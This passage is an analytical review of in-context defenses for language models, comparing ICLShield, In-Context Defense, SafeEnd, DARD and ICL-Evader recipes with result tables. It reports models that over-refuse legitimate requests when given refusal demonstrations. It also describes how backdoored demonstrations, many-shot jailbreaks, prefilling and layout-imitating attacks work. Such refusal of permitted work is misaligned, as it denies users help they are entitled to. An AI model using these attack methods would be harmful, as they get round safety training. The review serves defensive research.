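Similarity selection targets the denominator. If a clean review resembles the trigger but has a different label from the one the attacker wants, A should predict its label badly, so the review is evidence against A. This answers the objection about trigger-free examples, at least for examples close enough to the trigger. But the defender doesn't know the trigger, so ICLShield embeds the entire poisoned set of demonstrations and selects the clean examples whose embeddings are closest to it. The trigger may be only a few words in a long prompt, so the selected reviews may just be about similar films. The rule also doesn't exclude reviews with the attacker's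 label, and those reviews would fit A very well.

Confidence selection looks for examples with a high numerator, the probability of the correct label under T. The defender can't observe T separately, so ICLShield selects the clean examples whose correct labels get the highest probability with the poisoned prompt. Ren and colleagues justify this by noting that a successful backdoor leaves accuracy on clean inputs high. But that property also makes the clean factor 1, so an example that the model labels confidently with the poisoned prompt may fit A as well as T, in which case the ratio doesn't improve. If the poisoned prompt also biases the model towards "positive", the most confident examples may be mostly positive ones.

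Because both scores come from the poisoned prompt, whoever wrote the poisoned demonstrations can partly influence which clean examples the defense selects. The attacks in these tests predate ICLShield and did not exploit this. Neither score depends on the query, though, so a developer can select the examples once for each template and reuse them.

The ablation tests, which remove or change parts of the method, used film reviews and GPT-Neo-1.3B. Without a defense, the attack succeeded in 92.2 percent of cases. Similarity selection alone reduced this to 43.9 percent, confidence selection alone to 38.5 and the two together to 36.0. Random selection was about 9 points worse than the full method, which implies a rate of about 45 percent. Most of the benefit in this test therefore came from adding clean examples, however they were selected.

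Other figures suggest that selection matters more. In a further test with four to seven examples, Ren and colleagues report additional reductions of 18 to 51 percent, apparently also relative to random selection. These reductions are hard to reconcile with a gap of 9 points. They found that the gains slowed after six examples.

Zhao and colleagues had earlier tested their own attack against Mo and colleagues' clean demonstrations. The average attack success rate on five OPT models fell only from 94.3 to 83.7 percent, and on OPT-6.7B it stayed at 99.2 percent. ICLShield reduced attack success on OPT-6.7B from 99.8 to 30.4 percent. Its larger reduction could come from better selection of demonstrations, but their number or their place in the prompt could also explain it.

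### Results

Ren and colleagues report that their method lowered attack success by an average of 29 percentage points across their main tests, compared with about 3 points each for a filtering method and a translation method. The average covers very different cases, including some in which the attack hardly worked even without a defense. The table shows some of the results, in percent. AG's News tests sorting news stories by topic, and GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems.

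| Test | Model | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, ICLShield | Clean accuracy, no defense | Clean accuracy, ICLShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | GPT-Neo-1.3B | 92.2 | 36.0 | 78.3 | 77.3 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | GPT-NeoX-20B | 99.5 | 38.4 | 90.0 | 85.8 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | LLaMA-3-8B | 47.6 | 17.2 | 94.7 | 94.4 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | OPT-30B | 99.7 | 35.2 | 88.0 | 85.6 |
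| Film reviews (SST-2) | OPT-66B | 100.0 | 76.4 | 87.6 | 68.6 |
| AG's News | GPT-Neo-2.7B | 97.0 | 9.3 | 69.3 | 53.8 |
| AG's News | GPT-NeoX-20B | 20.4 | 9.3 | 69.1 | 51.9 |
| GSM8K | LLaMA-2-7B | 86.3 | 14.9 | not reported | not reported |
| GSM8K | LLaMA-3-8B | 98.3 | 64.3 | not reported | not reported |

On film reviews, about a third of attacks typically still succeeded against ICLShield, and clean accuracy fell modestly. The defense did much worse on OPT-66B, where 76 percent of attacks still succeeded and clean accuracy fell by 19 points. It worked much better on OPT-30B, so the failure may be related to model size, but one model isn't enough to establish that.

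The loss of clean accuracy is clearest in the news results. With the defense, attack success fell below 10 percent in three of the four models, but clean accuracy dropped in all four, in the worst case from 69 to 52 percent. On GPT-NeoX-20B, the defense lowered attack success by 11 points and clean accuracy by 17. As with the question classifier in the earlier tests, some of the drop in attack success may come from models predicting other wrong labels. Neither selection rule balances the four news topics, which might explain part of the lost accuracy.

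In the table, an attack succeeds if the planted reasoning step appears in the answer. On arithmetic, ICLShield protected LLaMA-2-7B better than LLaMA-3-8B. With the defense, the planted step still appeared in 64 percent of LLaMA-3-8B's answers, and 47 percent of its answers matched the attacker's final result, down from 69 percent. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the defense reduced how often the planted step appeared to about 6 percent in both models, from 23 and 29 percent.

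The defense appears to work better on open-ended writing here than in the earlier tests on backdoored weights. When the attacker wanted negative sentiment, the average share of negative answers to requests with a trigger fell from 17.8 to 1.0 percent across four models. When the attacker wanted refusals, the average refusal rate fell from 55 to 11 percent. Ren and colleagues measured only how often the unwanted behavior appeared in these tests, so they would have missed any loss in the general quality of the answers.

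Without a defense, some of the attacks in the ICLShield tests were also much weaker than in the original study. On film reviews with GPT-Neo-2.7B, the attack succeeded 33.7 percent of the time, compared with 97.9 percent for Zhao and colleagues. On news stories with GPT-J, the rates were 26.3 and 94.4 percent. The ICLShield tests therefore did not always use the attack at full strength. The choice of demonstrations may explain the difference, since Zhao and colleagues note that their attack is sensitive to it.

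That problem is greatest for the commercial models. Without a defense, the attack succeeded in 5.6 to 6.9 percent of cases on GPT-3.5 and 7.2 to 11.8 percent on GPT-4o. ICLShield reduced every rate to below 4 percent, which is a large relative reduction but less than 10 percentage points. Some of the attack's apparent successes were probably ordinary errors, since GPT-3.5 also mislabeled 4.7 percent of clean film reviews.

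## Refusal demonstrations against harmful examples in the prompt

In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills the prompt with harmful requests and helpful answers. Correctly labeled film reviews don't help against this, so the defender adds refusal demonstrations. A safety-trained model usually refuses a harmful request when it arrives alone, so the demonstrations only have to restore that behavior after a long run of examples has weakened it.

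In-Context Defense (2023) puts one or more refusals before the user's text, while SafeEnd (May 2026) puts a single refusal after it. SafeEnd did far better when its designers compared the two, but their theory doesn't explain why.

### How the attack grows with the number of examples

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) studied the attack soon after models began to accept very long prompts. On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect, but 256 worked consistently. On a set of yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough to change the answers of all five models they tested, including GPT-4. The examples didn't have to cover the topic of the final request, as long as they were varied.

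Anil and colleagues found that the growth follows a power law. If n is the number of harmful examples, then

−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C × n^(−α) + K

The left side measures how unlikely a harmful answer is, averaged over many requests, and falls as n grows. C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly additional examples help the attacker, and K is the level the curve approaches with unlimited examples.

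A hypothetical example shows why α matters most. Suppose K is 0 and the attack succeeds once the left side falls to 1, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 37 percent. The attacker then needs n = C^(1/α) examples, which is 64 when C = 8 and α = 0.5. Doubling C raises this number to 256, while halving α instead raises it to 4,096.

In the tests by Anil and colleagues, safety training mostly raised C and left α almost unchanged, so the attack needed more examples but still worked. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on attacks paired with refusals can lower α substantially. The power law also describes how models learn harmless tasks from examples, so it may be hard to block this attack without damaging useful in-context learning.

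Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) proposed a different formula in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, in which each harmful example multiplies the odds of harmful behavior. The formula is close to the theory behind ICLShield. When they fitted it to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the tuned version started with lower odds, but enough examples overcame the difference. However, the Bayesian formula, the power law and two others fitted seven real models about equally well, so the shape of the curve is weak evidence about the mechanism.

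*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that the length of the prompt affected an attack's success more than the number or harmfulness of the examples in it, and that adding examples didn't always raise the success rate.

### In-Context Defense

*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced both a short version of the attack and a defense against it. To build the defense, the developer gives a few harmful requests to a safety-trained model without any attack and pairs each request with the model's refusal. The developer then puts the same pairs before every user query. The defense requires no access to weights or token probabilities.

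Two refusal demonstrations were often enough to defend against the jailbreaks of the time. One attack appends a string of characters optimized on other models. Its success rate on Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, fell from 60 to 4 percent. Against PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, the rate fell from 20 to 2 percent on GPT-4 but only from 59 to 48 percent on Vicuna. The demonstrations added at most 2 percent to the running time.

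Neither of these attacks puts harmful demonstrations in the prompt. Wei and colleagues tested the defense on Vicuna against an attack that does, and the defense weakened quickly. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Defense | 1 harmful example | 5 harmful examples | 10 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 45 | 87 |
| One refusal | 2 | 38 | 59 |
| Two refusals | 1 | 36 | 56 |

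Their theory seems at first to promise more. It treats the model as a mixture of a harmful and a safe way of responding, with weights λ and 1 − λ. Each demonstration favors one of the two by a log-likelihood ratio of at least Δ. To bring the risk within ε of the purely harmful model, it is enough for the attacker to supply

k ≥ (1/Δ) × (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε))

harmful demonstrations. For the defender, who wants to get within ε of the purely safe model, the formula has 1 − λ in place of λ. Safety training makes λ small, so the defender appears to have the easier job. With λ = 0.01, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.05, nine harmful demonstrations are enough for the attacker and four refusals for the defender.

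But the defender's result assumes a prompt that contains no harmful demonstrations. In this example the harmful side has a weight of only 1 percent to begin with, so the model already meets the 5 percent target without any refusals. If h harmful demonstrations and s refusals share a prompt, and each carries a ratio of exactly Δ, the same assumptions give

log odds of the harmful side = ln(λ / (1 − λ)) + Δ × (h − s)

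With ten harmful demonstrations and two refusals, the log odds are −4.6 + 8 = 3.4, and the harmful side has a weight of about 97 percent. The defender needs nine refusals in total to bring that weight back below 5 percent. On this theory, each additional harmful example requires one more refusal, so the defense is impractical against an attacker who sends hundreds.

In-Context Defense also helped only slightly against longer attacks. When Anil and colleagues attacked Claude 2.0 with 205 harmful examples, it lowered the attack success rate on requests about deception from 61 to 54 percent. A written warning before and after the user's text lowered the rate to 2 percent, though they left the warning's effect on ordinary use to future work. Chen and colleagues, who describe In-Context Defense as inserting ten refusals, found a similar drop on Llama 3.1 8B, from 63.5 to 55.0 percent.

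### SafeEnd and the idea of implicit fine-tuning

SafeEnd appends one fixed refusal demonstration to the attacker's text. The model receives the harmful examples, then the final request, then the refusal. The defender uses the same demonstration for every model and query, and doesn't have to detect an attack first.

Chen and colleagues justify this with a theory of in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning. Each small step of fine-tuning makes a training answer more probable. Earlier research had shown that examples in a prompt can have a similar effect on a model's internal computation. On this view, a prompt with N harmful examples acts like a brief, temporary round of fine-tuning on those N examples. It shifts the model's internal representation of the request, Z(x), by roughly

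ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η / N) × Σ ∇Z(x) ∇L_i

Here L_i measures how improbable the model finds the i-th harmful answer, ∇ stands for the rate of change as the weights change, and η is the size of the step. The refusal is supposed to add a shift in the opposite direction:

ΔZ(x) ≈ ΔZ_harmful(x) + ΔZ_safe(x)

They argue that one refusal can outweigh many harmful examples because safety training has taught the model to map many different harmful requests to one compact "refusal" region. A refusal demonstration would push the model strongly toward this region, while the harmful examples push it weakly and in scattered directions.

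The derivation is weaker than the paper suggests. It defines the representation after the examples as the one a fine-tuning step would produce, then approximates that step, so it assumes the equivalence and only works out what follows. The formula also divides by N, which makes the shift an average. If the examples have similar effects, 16 of them shift the representation no further than one does, unless η grows with N. The formula therefore doesn't explain why more examples make the attack stronger, which was its purpose.

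Their measurements are more persuasive. They recorded the internal state of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of a harmful request, then projected these states onto two axes chosen to capture the main differences within a set of harmful and harmless prompts. After one harmful example, the states lay among those of harmful prompts. As the number of examples rose to two, four, eight and 16, the states moved closer to the harmless side with each increase, and at 16 they lay on it.

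This shows a steady drift but doesn't show that harmful training signals cause it. Any long run of answered questions might make the model treat a request as more ordinary, and a comparison with harmless examples would have helped rule that out. The published measurements also cover only the attack, so they don't show whether refusal demonstrations reverse the drift.

### What a refusal after the request can change

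A more basic problem is that ΔZ_safe(x) is zero at every token of the request in Llama, Qwen and most other language models. These models use causal attention, so they compute each token's representation only from that token and the ones before it. The request x therefore has the same representation whether or not a refusal follows it.

The refusal can still affect the answer. The model predicts the first word of its answer from its state at the end of the prompt, and that state can draw on the harmful examples, the request and the refusal. So SafeEnd could work well without moving the request back to the "harmful" region, but an explanation of why it works would then have to concern the model's state at the end of the prompt.

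What stands at the end is unclear. The paper's appendix prints the added demonstration, in which a user asks how to get around security checks and the assistant apologizes, declines and points to security guidelines. It doesn't show what comes after that. Chen and colleagues describe the demonstration as standing "immediately before generation", which leaves at least three possibilities:

- The prompt opens a new assistant turn straight after the refusal. The most recent request is then the defender's own, and the model might simply add to that refusal without returning to the attacker's request.
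- The defender repeats the attacker's request after the refusal. The second copy can then take the refusal into account, and SafeEnd becomes a form of In-Context Defense with the refusal next to the request. The order that Chen and colleagues give contains no second copy, however.
- The demonstration sits inside the user's message as plain text. The model then has to work out which of two requests it should answer.

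The results on harmless tasks are evidence against the simplest version of the first possibility, that the model just kept refusing. If it had, it would also have failed at arithmetic, but Llama's score on GSM8K fell only from 78.1 to 77.8 percent. If the prompts had the same format in both kinds of test, the model must have gone back to the unanswered question when that question was harmless.

A plausible explanation is that the refusal affects the first few words of the answer. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, cite earlier findings that safety training mainly changes how a model begins its reply. A refusal late in the prompt might be enough to make a model begin with "Sorry" when the request already looks suspicious, but not when it is an arithmetic problem. Chen and colleagues also found that the same refusal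 had much less effect at the start or in the middle of the prompt, which fits this explanation but also several others. Nobody seems to have tested these explanations against each other.

### SafeEnd's results

The table compares the two defenses on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Crescendo and X-Teaming are attacks that work up to a harmful request over several turns of conversation. The figures are attack success rates in percent, as judged by LlamaGuard-3.

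| Model | Attack | No defense | In-Context Defense | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Many-shot | 63.5 | 55.0 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Crescendo | 77.0 | 66.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Many-shot | 39.5 | 34.0 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Crescendo | 48.8 | 41.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | Many-shot | 10.2 | 9.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | Crescendo | 46.0 | 44.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | X-Teaming | 89.3 | 88.0 | 0.0 |
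| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Many-shot | 10.5 | 9.8 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Crescendo | 57.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | X-Teaming | 36.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |

On the two open models, SafeEnd stopped most of the many-shot attacks that In-Context Defense let through, and it also did better than a perplexity filter. On GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, many-shot jailbreaking rarely worked even without a defense, so SafeEnd gained only about 6 percentage points.

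The results don't fit the theory well. In all the tests of many-shot jailbreaking and PANDAS, a refined version of it, between 3.5 and 4.9 percent of attacks succeeded against SafeEnd, whether the success rate without the defense was 10 percent or 96 percent. If the refusal cancelled a fixed amount of drift, stronger attacks should have succeeded more often. SafeEnd also did best against Crescendo and X-Teaming, with no successful attacks in any of the 16 tests, even though these attacks don't rely on a long run of harmful examples.

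Errors by the judge could explain the constant remainder. If LlamaGuard-3 wrongly marked about 4 percent of safe replies as unsafe, a perfect defense would still have a measured rate of about 4 percent. But the same errors should also have appeared with Crescendo and X-Teaming. Examples of the defended replies would make such uniform results easier to interpret, because a refusal of the attacker's request and a remark about security checks would both count as safe.

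The number of examples in the attacks is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues give 32 for their main results, but in their test of longer attacks, Llama reached 63.5 percent at 64 examples, and Qwen rose from 22.0 percent at 32 examples to 39.5 percent at 256. The undefended rates in the main results may therefore be each model's worst case. This makes the exact size of the gains uncertain, especially for Qwen, but it could hardly explain Llama's drop from 63.5 to 4.2 percent.

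SafeEnd did not weaken as the attacks grew from 32 to 256 examples. The attack success rate stayed at about 4 percent or less on Llama and Qwen. On Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, it stayed at 2.5 percent or less, compared with undefended rates of 10.7 and 12.1 percent at 256 examples. This stability is the best evidence that SafeEnd works differently from In-Context Defense, which never showed it.

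It is unclear whether SafeEnd would keep working on longer prompts. Attack success rates can stay near zero while the probability of a harmful response slowly rises, which is why Anil and colleagues preferred to measure log-probabilities. The same measurement would show whether SafeEnd lowers α or only raises C. Chen and colleagues also used fairly short prompts. In the setting for which they give lengths, the GPT-4o prompts averaged 2,649 tokens with the refusal added, whereas Anil and colleagues tested prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens.

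With SafeEnd, no model lost more than 0.7 points across five general and two long-context benchmarks. On a prompt with 64 harmful examples, SafeEnd added about 0.05 seconds to Llama's running time, compared with 0.3 seconds for In-Context Defense.

### The cost in refused harmless requests

General benchmarks are a poor test for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, because few of their questions sound dangerous. Wei and colleagues wrote that In-Context Defense avoids over-refusal, but they based this on scores for language tasks and ordinary conversation, which hardly changed. Panda, Nizar and Wick noted in *LLM Improvement for Jailbreak Defense* that researchers working on jailbreak defenses typically didn't investigate over-refusal.

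Chen and colleagues tested whether SafeEnd makes models refuse more safe questions, using XSTest, whose questions resemble harmful ones, and OKTest, which covers everyday questions. With SafeEnd, Llama's refusal rate rose from 9.0 to 9.2 percent on XSTest and from 8.0 to 8.4 percent on OKTest. Qwen's rose from 19.3 to 19.7 percent on XSTest and doubled on OKTest, from a very low 1.6 percent to 3.2 percent. They report no such rates for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

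Xue and colleagues found that plain refusal demonstrations did little against prefilling, an attack in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as an agreement to help, and the model has to continue from there. Prefilling gets around safety training that acts mainly on the opening words. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the demonstrations lowered the attack's success rate on Vicuna 13B only from 91.3 to 86.0 percent, as judged by a model. In more than a quarter of 36 comparisons across AdvBench and a second set, the attack succeeded more often with the demonstrations than without them.

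The demonstration that worked shows the assistant starting to comply, then writing "However" and refusing. This teaches the model to refuse even after it has begun to comply. It cut the attack success rate to 6.3 percent on Vicuna 13B, but 84.8 percent of attacks still succeeded on Mistral 7B. The defense was also weaker when Xue and colleagues combined prefilling with other standard jailbreaks. On Vicuna 7B, with a version that used several different "However" replies, 10 percent of plain prefilling attacks on the second set succeeded, compared with 72 to 78 percent of the combined attacks.

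The demonstrations also made most of the models refuse harmless queries much more often, and larger models did no better. Xue and colleagues suggest that this happens because sentences of this kind are rare in training text. A simpler reason may be that every demonstration ends in a refusal. A model could learn the rule "refuse" instead of "refuse if the request is harmful", since both rules fit the examples equally well.

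Tests on two models that answer questions about medical images give this some support. Xue, Abbasi-Asl and Pedarsani (2026), in *Enhancing the Safety of Medical Vision-Language Models by Synthetic Demonstrations*, varied the number of refusal demonstrations and counted replies without refusal keywords as compliance. The results for Llava-Med-v1, in percent, were as follows.

| Refusal demonstrations | Compliance with harmful queries | Refusal of harmless queries |
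|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.6 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 17.9 | 30.6 |
| 4 | 13.4 | 22.8 |
| 8 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| 16 | 32.6 | 6.3 |

With two refusal demonstrations, the model refused to answer nearly a third of legitimate clinical questions. Adding more demonstrations reduced that share, but using more than four also weakened the protection. Llava-Med-v1.5 refused harmless questions barely more often than before, and its compliance with harmful ones fell only from 61.5 to 44.8 percent with two demonstrations.

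The proposed remedy replaces some of the refusals with harmless questions that the assistant answers, so that the examples show which requests to refuse and which to answer. A developer can adjust the proportion to favor fewer harmful answers or fewer needless refusals. SafeEnd includes only one refusal and no answered questions, so its low over-refusal rates are surprising given these results. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the models and the position of the refusal differ, but other researchers need to check SafeEnd's rates before a developer relies on them.

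## Demonstrations of attacks with the correct labels

A defender who can guess what an attack will look like can put examples of it in the prompt, each with the answer it should get. In the film-review prompt, one such demonstration might be:

> The plto went nowhere and the jokse fell flat. → negative

The misspellings represent any change an attacker might make. The defender hopes the model will learn from a few such examples that the change does not affect the label.

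The idea comes from adversarial training, in which developers attack a model, add the attacked inputs to its training data with their true labels and train it again. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, write the two methods as versions of one problem. Let D be the demonstrations, θ the weights, x a query with true label y, and δ a change that the attacker may make to the query. The loss L is high when the model h answers wrongly. Adversarial training looks for the weights that do best, on average, against the worst change:

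min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(h(x + δ | D, θ), y) ]

The in-context version leaves θ alone. It changes the inputs of the demonstrations by δ* and keeps their labels:

min over δ* of E[ max over δ of L(h(x + δ | D + δ*, θ), y) ]

A prompt holds far fewer examples than a training set, so the model has to learn how to handle attacks from only a handful of cases. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) presents a theoretical study of a different approach, in which a simplified model becomes robust during training and then needs only clean demonstrations for each new task.

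### What retrieval does to robustness

Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, studied prompts whose demonstrations come from a retriever, a search tool that picks the labeled examples most similar to each query. Before adding any defense, they measured how retrieval itself affects robustness by comparing three retrievers with random selection, giving Llama 2 7B eight demonstrations on each of six classification datasets. Attack success here is the share of clean accuracy that an attack removes, so a drop in accuracy from 80 to 40 percent counts as 50 percent. The table shows averages over the six datasets.

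| What the attack changes | Random demonstrations | Retrieved demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Query: typos (TextBugger) | 53.6 | 49.6–50.1 |
| Query: similar words (TextFooler) | 55.7 | 51.5–52.4 |
| Query: words that fit the context (BERT-Attack) | 67.7 | 59.8–63.5 |
| Demonstrations: wording | 24.1 | 27.7–31.5 |
| Demonstrations: labels | 88.8 | 88.9–91.2 |
| Demonstrations: labels, with the label balance fixed | 59.8 | 53.0–56.4 |

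Retrieval helped against all three attacks on the query, by about 3 to 8 points, but its results against attacks on the demonstrations were mixed. Rewording, a variant of the attack by Wang and colleagues, succeeded more often when the demonstrations came from a retriever. Yu and colleagues conclude that models rely too heavily on retrieved examples, which is plausible, since a demonstration that resembles the query should carry more weight. But retrieved demonstrations were safer when the attacker had to keep the number of each label unchanged. Much of that advantage comes from question classification, where attack success fell from 41 percent to 10 percent or less.

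### DARD

DARD, short for Demonstration Augmentation Retrieval Defences, adds attacked examples to the retriever's pool. Yu and colleagues ran the three query attacks on training examples from RTE, a dataset in which the model judges whether a passage supports a statement. They added the 16,206 altered versions that fooled the model to the pool with their true labels. The retriever still chose eight demonstrations per query, but it could use only one version of each original. Without this limit, most of the demonstrations were variants of a single example, and accuracy and robustness both fell. Students who read samples of the altered queries labeled 82 to 87 percent of them correctly, which suggests that most of the true labels still fit after the changes.

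The table gives attack success, averaged over the three attacks, and clean accuracy. BM25 looks for shared words, while SBERT and Instructor compare embeddings.

| Retriever | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, DARD | Clean accuracy, no defense | Clean accuracy, DARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 74.1 | 63.0 | 71.5 | 74.4 |
| SBERT | 88.2 | 58.5 | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| Instructor | 82.5 | 71.7 | 73.3 | 71.3 |

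Yu and colleagues compare all three versions with undefended BM25, so they report a gain of about 15 points for the best one. Compared with undefended SBERT, the gain is nearly 30 points.

Even so, the defended model answered only about 30 percent of attacked queries correctly, which is worse than guessing between two labels. This follows from its clean accuracy of 72.2 percent and the attack success rate of 58.5 percent. An adversarially trained model also got about 30 percent right, because its higher clean accuracy offset a slightly higher attack success rate of 60.5 percent.

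The test conditions also favored DARD. Yu and colleagues used one dataset and attacked the defended model with the same three methods they had used to build the pool. They chose which training examples to attack by searching for neighbors of the test queries. A developer wouldn't have those queries in advance, but could attack the whole training set instead. The size of the pool is also uncertain, because they describe extracting 7,293 distinct examples from RTE but list only 2,489 training examples for that dataset.

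### ICL-Evader's defenses

In *ICL-Evader*, presented at the Web Conference, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested correctly labeled attacks on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 demonstrations. They used classifiers for toxic comments, illicit promotion and negative reviews. All three attacks change only the query, and the attacker doesn't need to test them on the model. One adds a false claim about the text's label. Another imitates the layout of the prompt, so that the model fails to identify which text to classify. The third places the text among harmless ones.

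The defense replaces 10 to 15 percent of the demonstrations (three or four out of 32) with attacked texts and their true labels. He and colleagues took these texts from the training data and kept the test texts separate. They define attack success as the percentage-point drop in recall, which is the share of target texts that the classifier catches. Each table cell shows this drop without the defense, then with it.

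| Task | Clean accuracy | False claim | Imitated layout | Buried text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 90.4 → 88.0 | 62.2 → 4.6 | 88.4 → 88.4 | 83.2 → 26.2 |
| Illicit promotion | 90.9 → 89.7 | 95.5 → 51.7 | 95.7 → 95.7 | 47.9 → 0.6 |
| Negative reviews | 94.6 → 92.5 | 95.3 → 5.8 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 95.3 → −2.6 |

For toxic comments, a few examples nearly eliminated the false-claim attack but lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. The same attack still worked about half the time on illicit promotion. The examples didn't help against the imitated layout, where the classifier still caught none of the attacked texts. He and colleagues explain that this attack exploits how the model reads the structure of the prompt, which labels don't address. Demonstrating the attack also repeats the confusing layout in the prompt, which may make matters worse.

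Randomized templates were designed to defend against this attack. The defender replaces the words that introduce each input and answer, such as "Question" and "Answer", with random strings that an attacker can't predict. On its own, this never lowered attack success in 18 tests covering six settings on three tasks, although the paper's introduction says it reduces attack success by up to 99.1 percent. Versions that also put random tags around the query lowered accuracy on illicit promotion by 14 to 20 points.

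A written warning worked well against many-shot jailbreaking for Anil and colleagues but did little here. It had no effect against any attack on film reviews, or against the imitated layout in any task, and it lowered the success of false claims by at most 9 points. Its largest reduction was 39 points, against buried toxic comments.

Combining all three methods worked much better. He and colleagues report the results as reductions in attack success. Adding each reduction to the undefended recall gives the share of attacked texts that the classifier caught, in percent:

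| Task | Defense | Clean accuracy lost | False claim | Imitated layout | Buried text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | None | – | 26 | 0 | 5 |
| Toxic comments | Stronger recipe | 11.6 | 83 | 94 | 100 |
| Toxic comments | Cheaper recipe | 4.2 | 80 | 0 | 100 |
| Illicit promotion | None | – | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| Illicit promotion | Stronger recipe | 11.0 | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Illicit promotion | Cheaper recipe | 7.1 | 30 | 32 | 100 |
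| Negative reviews | None | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative reviews | Single recipe | 2.5 | 100 | 53 | 100 |

According to the paper's abstract, a joint recipe mitigates all the attacks while lowering accuracy by less than 5 points. Two of the joint recipes stayed under that limit, but one did nothing against the imitated-layout attack and the other stopped it only about half the time. Protecting well against all three attacks lowered accuracy by around 11 points.

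The perfect scores for buried texts are suspicious. Without a defense, the classifier caught 88 percent of undisguised toxic comments, yet with the defense it caught every disguised one. The attacks only disguise target texts, so the attacked demonstrations presumably all carry the label "toxic", "illicit" or "negative". A model could then learn that the disguise itself means "toxic", when the defender wanted it to ignore the disguise. It might classify an innocent comment as toxic because it contained a similar claim. He and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary texts, but not on harmless texts with the features of an attack. An obvious remedy would be to add a few of those to the demonstrations, labeled harmless, much like the answered questions that balance refusal demonstrations.

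It is also unclear how the defenses would work on stronger models. He and colleagues didn't test them on DeepSeek V3.1, a much larger model. False claims lowered that model's recall on toxic comments by only 8 points, but the imitated layout still lowered it by 82. DeepSeek V3.1 classified best with no demonstrations, so adding demonstrations to include attacked examples might lower its accuracy.

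### When the attacker writes the demonstrations

DARD and the defenses in ICL-Evader protect a prompt with trustworthy demonstrations from a manipulated query. Neither study tested them with manipulated demonstrations, so we can't assume that the drop from 62.2 to 4.6 percent would also occur with a poisoned template.

In principle, this defense suits poisoned templates very well. In the theory behind ICLShield, ordinary reviews may not count against a perfect backdoor, but even one correctly labeled negative review that contains the trigger should count heavily against it. But to write that review, the defender must know the trigger or at least guess its form, and a defender who knew the trigger could also just delete it.

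Wang and colleagues' attack alters the inputs of demonstrations but keeps the labels correct, so an attacker's demonstration can look exactly like a defensive one. The two differ in how the alterations are chosen. DARD keeps changes that fool the model when they appear in a query, and the stable clean accuracy suggests that these changes do little harm in demonstrations. An attacker would instead search for changes that do harm there. Retrieved demonstrations were more vulnerable to rewording, so anyone able to write to DARD's pool would be well placed to attack.

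Developers have also used the idea against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads. Here too, the attack comes from outside the demonstrations. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) reports an early test. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes prompts that explain the attack and show examples of both successful attacks and the desired responses. The explanation took 88 tokens and the examples 100 to 200 on average, and their effect depended strongly on their position.

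### Does one attack's example protect against another?

Neither main study answers this. Yu and colleagues put all three of their attacks into the pool. In the study by He and colleagues, the single-defense tests used examples that matched the attack, and the combined recipes included all three kinds.

The best evidence comes from models for tables, which read labeled rows as context and predict the label of a new row. Djilani and colleagues replaced rows in the context with attacked versions, kept the labels and repeated this for up to 20 rounds. They attacked the original row each time, so the changes stayed within a set limit. The attacker in their tests could see the model's weights and the context. They used CAPGD, an attack that follows the model's gradients, and CAA, which runs CAPGD and then searches for a stronger attack.

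Rows attacked with CAPGD protected well against CAPGD but unevenly against CAA, a stronger attack. Over three datasets and two models, they raised accuracy under CAA by 0.7 to 19.8 points. The smallest gain was with TabPFNv2 on a dataset of phishing addresses, where they raised accuracy from 47.6 to 94.7 percent under CAPGD but only from 25.2 to 25.9 percent under CAA. Rows attacked with CAA raised accuracy under CAA to 69.4 percent. The largest gain was with TabICL on hospital data, where rows attacked with CAPGD raised accuracy under CAA from 30.5 to 50.3 percent, compared with 54.7 percent for rows attacked with CAA.

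These two attacks are closely related because one contains the other. Typos and false claims have much less in common, so we have little reason to expect examples of one to protect against the other.

### Effects on ordinary inputs

Correct labels don't guarantee that a demonstration helps. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 32 film reviews as demonstrations, after replacing between a quarter and all of the reviews with edited versions. The edits reversed the sentiment, for instance by changing "I can say" to "I can't say", and the researchers updated the labels to match. They tested the models on both ordinary and edited reviews. The table shows the percentage accuracy of some of the models by the share of demonstrations that were edited.

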